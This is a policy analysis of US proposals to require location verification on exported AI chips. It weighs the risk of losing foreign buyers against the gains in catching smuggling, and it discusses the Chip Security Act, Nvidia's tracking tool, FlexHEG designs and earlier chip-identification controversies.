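# Designing AI chip security requirements that keep foreign buyers

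## What is being asked of AI chips, and why buyers might leave

A chip security requirement makes the seller of an advanced AI chip maintain some way of showing where the chip is after export. The US Congress is close to adopting one for chips that American companies design. Lawmakers want it to expose smuggling, chiefly to China. The main objection is that foreign customers may suspect that whatever reports a chip's location could also leak data or let someone in the United States switch the chip off, and may turn to another supplier. Losing these customers would hurt US chip companies and defeat the rule, since a location check works only on chips that have it.

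### From the designer to the data center

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer is Nvidia, a Californian company. A chip is export-controlled when US law forbids shipping it to certain countries without a license. In 2022 the US government began limiting sales of top-end AI chips to China and some other countries. The rules vary by chip. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government still allows Nvidia's H200 processor into China case by case, while Congress is moving to bar the newer Blackwell generation by statute for at least 18 months.

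The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, enforces these controls but has trouble tracking the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave two reasons in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). First, factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American officers have few chances to notice or stop a suspect shipment. Second, the chip's designer often does not sell to the final user. A chip may go to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, before it reaches the company that will run it. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, meaning the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that the export rules do not allow.

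BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit the declared site abroad. Trade and licensing data record only what the parties declared, and a visit shows only where a machine was that day. Smugglers can also prepare for visits. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, in the Washington Examiner, describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

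### The scale of diversion

Nobody in the debate now disputes that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The scale is harder to establish. Tavenner cites an estimate, without saying who made it, that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which would equal the computing power of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

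The documented total is a minimum. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, and one case from March 2026 concerned a plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate total diversion from the known cases. Their estimates depend heavily on the share that stays hidden, and Feldgoise notes that it makes a large difference whether that share is 50% or 90%. If investigators have found *K* chips and a share *h* of all diversion remains hidden, the true total is *K* / (1 − *h*), which is twice *K* when *h* is 50% and ten times *K* when it is 90%. The same evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of five, so 450,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

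### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act*, which would change this (Huizenga, 2025). The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" with location verification on every covered chip before export. The term covers any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. The bill also offers buyers a possible benefit, since better detection of smuggling might allow looser controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries.

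The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and the case gave the bill new urgency.

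The committee's version set later deadlines than the original. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original's. The 180 days had become a year. Commerce's study of stronger mechanisms had moved from one year after enactment to two, and the department could then take another two years to impose them, if it chose to impose them at all.

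In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed another version for the House defense bill. It kept the one-year deadline but changed a reporting rule. The March text required Commerce to make companies report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, while the June text let Commerce decide whether to require those reports.

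The June version also defines a mechanism more broadly than the 2025 bill did. An exporter could meet the requirement with periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. A company headquartered in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could instead declare periodically that all its chips are accounted for, provided it can show that it has kept secure control of them. An exporter could also use a latency check, which tests a chip's location by timing a signal between the chip and a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place. Commerce could accept other methods if they gave significant confidence that a chip was where it was supposed to be. The amendment covers only data center chips and includes a disclaimer that it does not instruct Commerce to require a kill switch. It would, however, let Commerce keep a register of the location and current user of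 every covered chip abroad. The 2025 bill already included this power, and a wary buyer is likely to notice it.

Supporters have since tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July 2026, Senate managers planned to include it alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China protested the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill in July, while the Senate's stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

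On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and according to Faisal, Scott's approval was the only one the negotiators still needed.

As of December 4, 2026, the Act is not law, and negotiators have not published the final text of the defense bill, though they may do so within days. Faisal says the measure would instruct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), published in November, lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals as the options in the draft. Both accounts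 suggest that the negotiated bill still allows a choice of mechanisms. That would leave most of the design questions to Commerce, which will have until about December 2027 to decide what a chip must do if the one-year deadline also survives. Nvidia has already announced its own monitoring requirement for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

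### Firmware, attestation and remote disablement

Buyers worry partly about who controls a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it. The maker normally signs firmware cryptographically so that the chip will accept only versions signed with the maker's key. Whoever holds that key can therefore change how the chip behaves years after the sale.

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs, made with a key stored inside the chip. The Act instead uses the word to mean a company's declaration that all its chips are accounted for.

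Remote disablement, often called a kill switch, lets a vendor or government stop or slow a chip from a distance. A location check does not require a kill switch, but a firmware update could in principle add either one, and a buyer who cannot read the firmware cannot easily tell which one it added.

### The buyer's choice

A customer weighing a US chip against a rival's has something to lose either way. The choice fits in one line. The buyer stays with the US chip as long as

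*Q* + *S* > *D* + *L* + *C*

Here *Q* is the quality advantage of the US chip over the best alternative, measured in money after accounting for any difference in price. *S* is the cost of switching, such as rewriting software and retraining engineers. On the other side, *D* is the expected loss from a remote shutdown, or the probability of a shutdown times the damage it would do. *L* is the expected loss from leaked data, and *C* is the cost of complying with the requirement. A rival's chip may carry its own risks, so *D* and *L* should include only the extra risk from the US chip.

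In this invented example, a cloud company outside the United States plans to buy 10,000 chips. Over the life of the chips, it values their quality advantage at $60 million and expects switching to cost $40 million, so staying is worth $100 million to it. It estimates an 8% chance of a shutdown that would cost it $1 billion, which makes *D* $80 million. A 3% chance of a $500 million leak adds $15 million, and compliance adds $10 million. The total is $105 million, which is more than staying is worth, so the company leaves.

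Suppose instead that the mechanism plainly has no means of remote disablement, and the company lowers its estimate of a shutdown from 8% to 3%. *D* drops to $30 million, the right-hand side drops to $55 million, and the company stays with $45 million to spare. The tipping point in this example is 7.5%. Nobody can measure the probability of a political shutdown to within half a percentage point, so the company's beliefs about the chip can determine whether it stays, even when the engineering has not changed. This supports design choices whose main effect is to give the buyer evidence.

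| Design choice | Shutdown loss (*D*) | Leak loss (*L*) | Compliance cost (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency check without remote disablement | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Limits on the data sent | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Open firmware | Falls if the buyer can inspect it | Falls if the buyer can inspect it | Rises if the buyer does the inspecting |
| Independent testing | Falls if the buyer trusts the tester | Falls if the buyer trusts the tester | Rises if the buyer bears the fee |
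| Narrow scope | Falls for exempt buyers | Falls for exempt buyers | Disappears for exempt buyers |

These choices have little effect on the left-hand side, except that a mechanism that slowed the chip would reduce *Q*. Competitors can also reduce *Q* by improving their products, so a requirement that buyers tolerate today may drive them away in three years. Huizenga's June amendment makes some allowance for this by requiring Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are and allowing it to waive the requirement. But the conditions for a waiver are strict. Commerce would have to find an undue burden on US competitiveness, a conflict with national security interests and a volume of foreign chips that its other export powers could not deal with, and then give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative justification. By the time it had gathered the figures, many of these buyers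 might already have signed contracts elsewhere.

### Verification value

The government's side of the bargain needs a measure as well. The verification value of a mechanism is how much it raises the chance that someone notices a diverted chip, and a rough formula for it is

*V* = *c* × *f*

where *c* is the share of chips that the mechanism covers and *f* is the chance that it flags a covered chip after diversion. The count behind *c* has to take in advanced AI chips from every supplier. Otherwise a rule that drove away all but one customer would still score full coverage.

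When buyers leave, *c* falls. In another example with invented numbers, a strict mechanism flags 80% of diverted chips but keeps only half of the market, while a milder one flags 50% and keeps 90%. The strict mechanism scores 0.40 (0.8 × 0.5) and the milder one 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9). If the strict mechanism kept 60% of the market, it would score 0.48 and rank first, so arguing for either one requires an estimate of how many buyers would leave.

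The formula makes any mechanism look better than it is, because it assumes that smugglers pick chips at random, whereas a sensible smuggler looks for chips without the check. Many chips will lack it at first, because the June text applies to a chip when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already abroad comes under the rule only when it changes hands or moves again, and smugglers will not report those moves.

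In another respect, the formula is too harsh. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings, which does not require flagging every chip. If each chip in a stolen batch of 50 had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But the chances probably aren't independent, since a smuggler who learns to fool the check on one chip can probably fool it on all 50. A mechanism that is hard to defeat is therefore more useful than you would expect from its average detection rate. Any alarm would still only give BIS a lead to investigate.

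### Whose departure matters

Chinese buyers' reactions matter least to the outcome. Export controls already keep the best US chips from them, and a chip licensed for use in China is already in its declared location, so a location check adds little. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 chips for which it had licenses, although less advanced products still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter. If Chinese customers reject chips with a tracking mechanism, little verification value is lost.

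Buyers in third countries, neither China nor close US allies, matter far more. Lawmakers' suspicions center on intermediaries in Southeast Asia. At the December hearing, senators pressed Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check could uncover the most chip diversion in such places. Yet most customers there are presumably honest, and US law doesn't stop them from buying a competitor's chips. If they switch, location checks will cover fewer chips in the region where the government most wants coverage.

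Allied buyers probably divert fewer chips, so checking their machines yields fewer leads for the same expense and irritation. They may still fear a shutdown used as political pressure in a future dispute, and some are subject to privacy or data localization laws that restrict what a chip may send abroad. The June amendment would let Commerce set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Similarly, a November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary decide which buyers of certain chips need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

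## Three views of what a requirement should contain

Three camps are advising Congress and the Commerce Department on chip security mechanisms. The bill's sponsors and their allies want to require only a check on each chip's location. Trade associations and several think tanks argue that any government mandate, even a mild one, will make foreign customers distrust American chips. A smaller group of researchers proposes to develop stronger mechanisms in public, have the government certify them, and give buyers of certified chips easier access to US technology.

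### A location check and nothing more

Huizenga sponsored the House bill with three other Republicans and four Democrats, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version. The fullest defense of their approach is *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It takes the latency check as its model. The software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and run separately from the chip's computing work, much as temperature monitoring does now. It could not access the models or data on the chip or change the chip's performance, so even a smuggled chip would keep working.

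The group adds that data center operators already track the temperature and power use of each chip, and that power readings can reveal when a company is training a model. A location accurate to 50 miles reveals much less. But operators collect most of those readings for their own use, whereas a location check is meant to inform someone else.

CAIS Action Fund's legal claims are less secure. It says the Act forbids kill switches, spyware and backdoors (hidden ways into a system), but the wording it quotes only stops anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality. Huizenga's June amendment has a similar clause, and the same list of disclaimers preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers. A buyer's lawyer would conclude that the Act does not require a kill switch but does not ban one either. CAIS Action Fund also says location data would stay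 with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the amendment would let Commerce verify locations itself and demand information for its register from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips.

Supporters on the right stress how little the bill requires of industry. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that the bill doesn't require a particular method and that a firmware update would probably be enough. A small team of software engineers built a working latency check on the H100, an Nvidia data center chip, in a few weeks. The think tank hopes that an update could also locate chips that are already abroad. That would extend coverage to those chips only if their owners installed the update, which smugglers have strong reason not to do.

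Autumn Dorsey, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, likewise praised the bill for leaving the method to companies. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) noted that Nvidia already offered customers an optional location service and argued that only a requirement to use it was missing.

Companies may have less freedom than this suggests, since Rehman reads the committee's text as leaving the choice of method to Commerce. Rehman also sees a weakness in on-site audits, one of the options. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so smugglers could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at random or at very short notice.

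The sponsors' boldest claim is that a location check would increase exports. In a March 20 letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the two lead sponsors told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that new anti-diversion methods would "open new markets." CAIS Action Fund argues that the government now has two options when it suspects smuggling in a region. It can block all sales there, which pushes honest customers toward other suppliers, or it can allow the sales and tolerate the smuggling. If it could see which chips had moved, it could allow sales to the region and pursue only the smugglers.

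Suppose officials refuse licenses for any country where they expect smugglers to take more than 5% of the chips, and they expect 8% in one country. If a location check deterred half of that smuggling, the figure would drop to 4%, and honest companies there could buy chips that they cannot buy now. That gain depends on officials then granting the licenses, and the bill would impose the requirement without obliging them to grant any. The June amendment only tells Commerce to include in a report, due 210 days after enactment, any recommendations for looser export rules on chips that have security mechanisms.

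Six companies endorsed the sponsors' prediction in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, forecasting more sales, faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These companies specialize in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology, and a law that made exporters track chips would probably bring them business. Their expertise gives them no special insight into whether a cloud company in Jakarta would rather buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

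### Trust as a reason to have no mandate

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main lobby for US chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, accepted the goal of stopping diversion but refused to support mandates for mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The SIA also warned that hasty legislation could damage global trust in American semiconductors. DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* carries the full statement.

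Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, explained the trust argument more clearly in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. Flynn concedes that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objects to the government requiring it, because the requirement itself would suggest that Washington controls the technology. Flynn calls foreign customers' worries about American products unfounded, but such worries can still reduce sales, and Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking.

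In terms of the buyer's choice, Flynn is arguing that *D* and *L*, the expected losses from a shutdown and a leak, depend on who demanded the mechanism as well as on how it works. If so, better engineering can recover only part of the loss. But Flynn's argument also implies that a mandate's contents matter to buyers. Flynn objects in particular that the March text raised the possibility of "workload verification" (checks on what tasks a chip is running), and says this would make privacy fears worse. A narrower mandate should therefore frighten fewer buyers.

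Other critics expect a mild requirement to expand. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Senate's 2025 bill directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. RAND, a research institute, had already described two possible modifications in January 2024. Offline licensing lets a chip do only a certain amount of processing before its owner has to renew a license, and fixed sets limit which other chips a chip can communicate with. O'Grady fears that lawmakers will eventually require something of this kind.

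This fear has some basis. The June amendment still has Commerce study methods for preventing the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants to go much further than a location check. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was preparing legislation under which unlicensed chips would not start up. According to Newsroom America, he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would be checked before the chip could connect. A foreign buyer who follows Congress could reasonably expect more requirements to follow the location check.

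O'Grady also doubts that location is worth knowing. A server in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company might be using it to train a model, and its coordinates would be the same in both cases. This is a sound objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker one to using location to find chips that have physically entered China, which is what the sponsors have in mind.

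In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a location system would give attackers new ways in. He also argues that attaching the Act to the annual defense bill has cut short the debate on such risks.

The critics propose several alternatives. Flynn would give BIS more money and staff. The SIA and other associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends strengthening BIS and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conduct an independent review. It also recommends letting customers volunteer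 for verification in return for simpler access to US technology.

Chipmakers have a financial interest in this argument because they earn money on every chip they sell, including chips that are later smuggled, and would lose revenue if customers left. CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, whom it calls the White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. The same interest makes chipmakers attentive to their customers, so their warnings that buyers will leave deserve consideration, though their warnings about feasibility are easier to check.

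### What Nvidia can already do

Nvidia is a member of the SIA, which called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible, but Foster says the company said something different in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, he recalled that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not reply when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

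This is one participant's memory of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But other evidence supports this account. CAIS Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop." Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia made its own location tool compulsory for some customers. This makes it hard to keep arguing that a location check is infeasible for a recent chip in an internet-connected data center. It is fairer to object that such checks are untested, since a demonstration on a few H100s shows little about how they would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. Foster's account is not evidence about whether buyers would leave.

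The direct cost doesn't explain the industry's resistance either. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If American companies exported 250,000 covered chips a year (an invented figure), the most expensive network would add $50 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Audits, legal work and staff to handle alarms would add to this, but Transformer concludes that Nvidia's real concern is losing the trust of overseas customers and, with it, market share.

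Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The tool was optional until November 30, 2026, but neoclouds outside the United States must now use it. Nvidia also said that Congress should work with the administration to limit which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

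A voluntary tool leaves a gap because only honest customers sign up. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Nvidia says the tool covers at least 100,000 or so chips, but few of the smuggled ones are likely to be among them. Making the tool compulsory for neoclouds narrows the gap for them but leaves it open for everyone else.

The new rule also blurs Flynn's distinction between a company's decision and a government's. A neocloud in Malaysia now has to run an American company's location software or stop buying from that company, and the results go into American government audits. Its managers may see little difference between that and a federal mandate. Flynn's argument will look weaker if neoclouds accept the tool and keep ordering. If many switch to other suppliers instead, that would strengthen the argument and show that buyers can be driven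 away even when vendors run the tools.

### Conditional export controls

Both camps treat security features as a burden on the buyer but disagree over how heavy it is. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would attach a benefit to them. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes that export limits depend on how well a chip resists smuggling and misuse. The government would specify what a secure chip has to achieve, and companies would compete to build one.

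Burga applied the idea to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which in early 2025 extended some form of chip restriction to all but 18 countries. One exception let a single company in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. No limit applied to the country as a whole, so a smuggler could set up several shell companies online, for a few thousand dollars each, and order up to the limit through each one.

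Burga's plan begins by lowering the limit from 1,700 chips to 200 in places where diversion seems likely. These include India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, and countries that the US had already singled out over national security or missile technology. (The draft rule sets both limits in total processing performance, a measure of computing power. The limit falls from 26.9 million units to 3.2 million, and each H100 counts as roughly 15,800 units.) A company in one of these places could still import up to the old limit if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate from BIS.

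To earn the certificate, a chip model would need at least one of two features. The first would let the exporter and BIS confirm regularly, perhaps every month, that the chip had not gone to a forbidden place. Burga gives a latency check as an example. The second would make the chip much less useful for training powerful AI models when someone moved or misused it, for instance because its license had lapsed. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule's publication, and performance limits after ten months. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and removing it from many chips would have to be expensive.

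The chip's designer would have to prove all this. It could hire independent evaluators, invite hackers to attack the chip or pay rewards to people who found flaws. BIS would judge the evidence with help from the Defense Department and NIST, and one approval would cover every identical chip. Exporters would then report regularly on whether the chips still complied, and would have to tell BIS at once if they learned someone was defeating the feature. BIS could withdraw the certificate.

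The lower limit would add little to a smuggler's costs, but it would give sellers and officials many more chances to notice something odd. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would have to order through 50 shell companies, up from six under the old limit. At $3,000 each, 50 companies cost $150,000, compared with $250 million for the chips.

Burga argues that the plan carries little risk for national security because it only adds restrictions. Even if a certified feature proved easy to defeat, the limits would be no looser than before. The plan is less attractive to buyers. A Malaysian company that could already import 1,700 ordinary chips would now need certified ones to keep the same allowance, and it might see this more as a penalty on ordinary chips than as a reward for secure ones. Burga acknowledges that the government could instead loosen the limits for secure chips and leave the limits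 for other chips unchanged. That would be better for buyers, but any failure of the certified feature would then do some harm to national security.

A 2016 BIS rule is a partial precedent. It exempted sensitive data from the normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a high standard, and all the major US cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. This shows that companies will build a security feature to escape an export rule. It is weaker evidence about buyers, because encryption protects the customer's own data, whereas a location check protects the interests of the US government and customers have no reason of their own to want one.

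BIS has since announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, so Burga's numbers are now mainly an illustration. The principle could still apply to other export limits. The June amendment requires a report on looser rules for chips with mechanisms, and that report would be one place to consider it. Burga also accepts that a universal requirement would be reasonable for a well-understood mechanism such as a latency check, so Burga and the bill's sponsors largely agree on the location check. Burga would reserve the conditional approach for features that still need years of research.

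### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious of these features is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a device meant to prove to outsiders that a chip is following agreed rules without showing them what the chip is computing. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview.

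The design places a second, much smaller processor beside each powerful AI chip and encloses both in a tamper-proof case. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the small processor as a supervisor that checks every instruction and data transfer against the rules. These might cap the total computation in a training run, restrict the size of a dataset or allow only licensed uses. The supervisor can issue a proof that the chip has kept to the rules, or enforce a limit when the chip is about to exceed it. The design is called "flexible" because the parties can change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

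*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of building these guarantees. Manufacturers could design the parts into new chips or fit them to existing ones, and firmware or software changes could provide some of the functions. One design, the interlock, routes all data to and from the chip through the supervisor, which can then monitor it. The plan also uses encryption to control which chips can form a cluster, which matters because training a leading model takes thousands of chips at once.

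A FlexHEG would be far more intrusive than a location check. It observes the work on the chip and can stop that work, which CAIS Action Fund assures buyers a latency check could not do. To reassure buyers, its designers want the whole system to be open source, so that any government or company could examine it, and they envisage several countries agreeing on the rules. A buyer's government might then have a say in what the supervisor enforces, which no version of the Chip Security Act offers.

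International agreement could also limit buyers' alternatives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, considers "comprehensive deployment," in which every chip above some level of performance would carry the device. If Chinese and European chips had to carry it too, customers could not avoid the device by changing suppliers, and buyer flight would largely cease to be a problem. This would require an international body that could decide which chips are relevant to AI, whether to exempt consumer GPUs, and whether to restrict or prohibit clusters without the device. No such body exists, and if the United States acted alone, it would face the full risk of losing customers.

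FlexHEGs were still a concept in 2025, and they come too late for the Act's first deadline. The June amendment calls for techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and it explicitly does not require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. FlexHEGs might become relevant in Commerce's later study of stronger mechanisms.

### Where the views part

The camps disagree most about whether security features change what customers buy. The sponsors expect customers to choose on performance and reliable supply, and Transformer noted that Huawei remained far behind American companies in quality and scale. Flynn and the SIA expect suspicion of the features to offset part of that lead, especially as Chinese products improve. Burga's plan depends on buyers being wary enough of the features to want something in return, but still wanting American chips enough to accept the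 bargain. Past purchases are better evidence than forecasts from companies that sell chips or tracking services.

Even if buyers stayed, a location check without remote disablement might not be worth having, because it gives investigators a lead but leaves the smuggler with a working chip. CAIS Action Fund thinks that lead justifies the law, while Foster's plans for operating licenses imply that it is only a start. Burga's draft would accept either kind of feature, so a company could earn the certificate with a location check and without the throttling that buyers fear.

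CAIS Action Fund says that the location software would be transparent and under the owner's control, but a customer abroad would need some way to confirm that the software did nothing else. FlexHEG researchers rely on open designs for this, and Burga relies on outside evaluators and hostile testing. These methods are good at finding a flaw or a hidden function, but it is harder to show that a chip has none, particularly when the maker can send it new firmware after the test. The trust objection also assumes that many buyers would not believe the result.

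The camps also differ over how narrow a requirement can be and still catch smugglers. The June amendment already covers only data center chips, and Burga would tighten limits only in places with a high risk of diversion. Each exemption spares honest customers but also gives smugglers another way to get chips. If Flynn is right that a mandate does its damage by signaling American control, exempting customers may not fully reassure them, because Washington could extend the rule later.

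## How buyers have responded to built-in security features

Chipmakers have put identification and security features into their products before, and customers' reactions partly test Flynn's forecast that a mandate will drive buyers away. In the two older cases, both from the personal computer market, the maker changed its design after objections, and there is little sign that buyers left. In the newer cases, which involve Nvidia, most of the refusals came from the Chinese government, while Chinese companies kept trying to buy.

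### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999, Intel announced that its next desktop processor, the Pentium III, would carry a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel hoped banks and online shops would use the number to recognize a customer's machine, and companies would use it to keep track of their computers. Privacy groups pointed out that websites could also use it to follow a person across the internet. Two American groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside," a play on Intel's advertising.

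Intel had planned to ship the chip with its serial number switched on, but within days of the objections it promised a utility that would switch the number off by default. The utility was software, and other software could get around it. The German magazine *c't* found that a program could turn the number back on without the restart that Intel had said was necessary. Zero-Knowledge Systems, a Canadian privacy company, wrote a web component that crashed the computer and read the number as it restarted, before Intel's utility had loaded. PC makers could also disable the number in the firmware that starts the computer, which was harder to undo.

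In November 1999, a technology panel of the European Parliament asked legislators to consider keeping chips with serial numbers out of European citizens' computers. In April 2000, Intel said its next desktop processor would have no serial number.

The boycott had no visible effect on Intel's sales. Its revenue rose 12% in 1999, to $29.4 billion, even though switching was easy. Processors from its rival AMD ran the same programs and had no readable serial number, so *S*, the cost of switching, was close to zero for most buyers. However, Intel had already promised to turn the number off by the time the Pentium III went on sale, so nobody knows how the chip would have sold with the number permanently on. AMD also won customers with a fast new processor from August 1999, which would make a small effect of the boycott impossible to detect.

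Turning off the serial number reassured buyers but defeated its purpose, because a bank cannot rely on an identifier that most of its customers have disabled. In the formula for verification value, this cut *c*, the share of chips covered, to nearly zero. Intel could accept that loss because the serial number was a minor feature that no law required, but a government that wants to catch smugglers cannot.

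Since about 2013, Intel has again included a readable identification number in processors, this time in many of its Xeon server chips. The number is set at the factory and helps data center operators find which processor in a large fleet is producing errors. Firmware can lock it so that software cannot read it. No comparable boycott followed, probably because the buyers were companies managing their own equipment and had a use for the number. Buyers of AI chips are more like these companies than like home users in 1999, though a location report would be less useful to them than an identifier.

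### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside a processor, that stores cryptographic keys and keeps a record of which software a computer started. It can use the keys and the record for attestation. An industry consortium led by American companies, now called the Trusted Computing Group, wrote the specification. Critics feared that software and media companies would use the module to control what people ran on their own computers.

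TPM 1.2, from 2003, addressed part of the privacy complaint by letting a chip prove it was genuine without revealing which chip it was. A check for diversion could not use this method, because investigators need to know which chip has moved.

Beijing had a different objection to TPM 1.2, which required two American algorithms, RSA and SHA-1, and did not let manufacturers substitute others. China already restricted foreign encryption products, and in 2007 its cryptography regulator published a rival design, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which used Chinese algorithms. PC makers commonly sold computers in China with the TPM missing or turned off, and Chinese customers kept buying foreign brands. For a location check, that outcome would be as bad as losing the buyers, because either way the check would cover fewer chips.

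The consortium then changed the design. TPM 2.0, published in 2014, lets manufacturers choose among algorithms, including China's SM2, SM3 and SM4. This let Nationz, a Chinese chip company, make TPM 2.0 chips that used Chinese cryptography. Unlike Intel with the Pentium III, the consortium kept the feature and altered it to suit a foreign government.

In 2013, before the final specification was out, Germany's federal information security agency warned that government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would lose some control over their machines if they combined Windows 8 with the new version, TPM 2.0. A choice of algorithms lets a government trust the cryptography, but it does not settle who decides what the module does or whether the owner can turn it off. Similarly, if an AI chip signed its location reports with the buyer's national algorithms, the buyer might trust the cryptography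 but still fear that the chip could be shut down.

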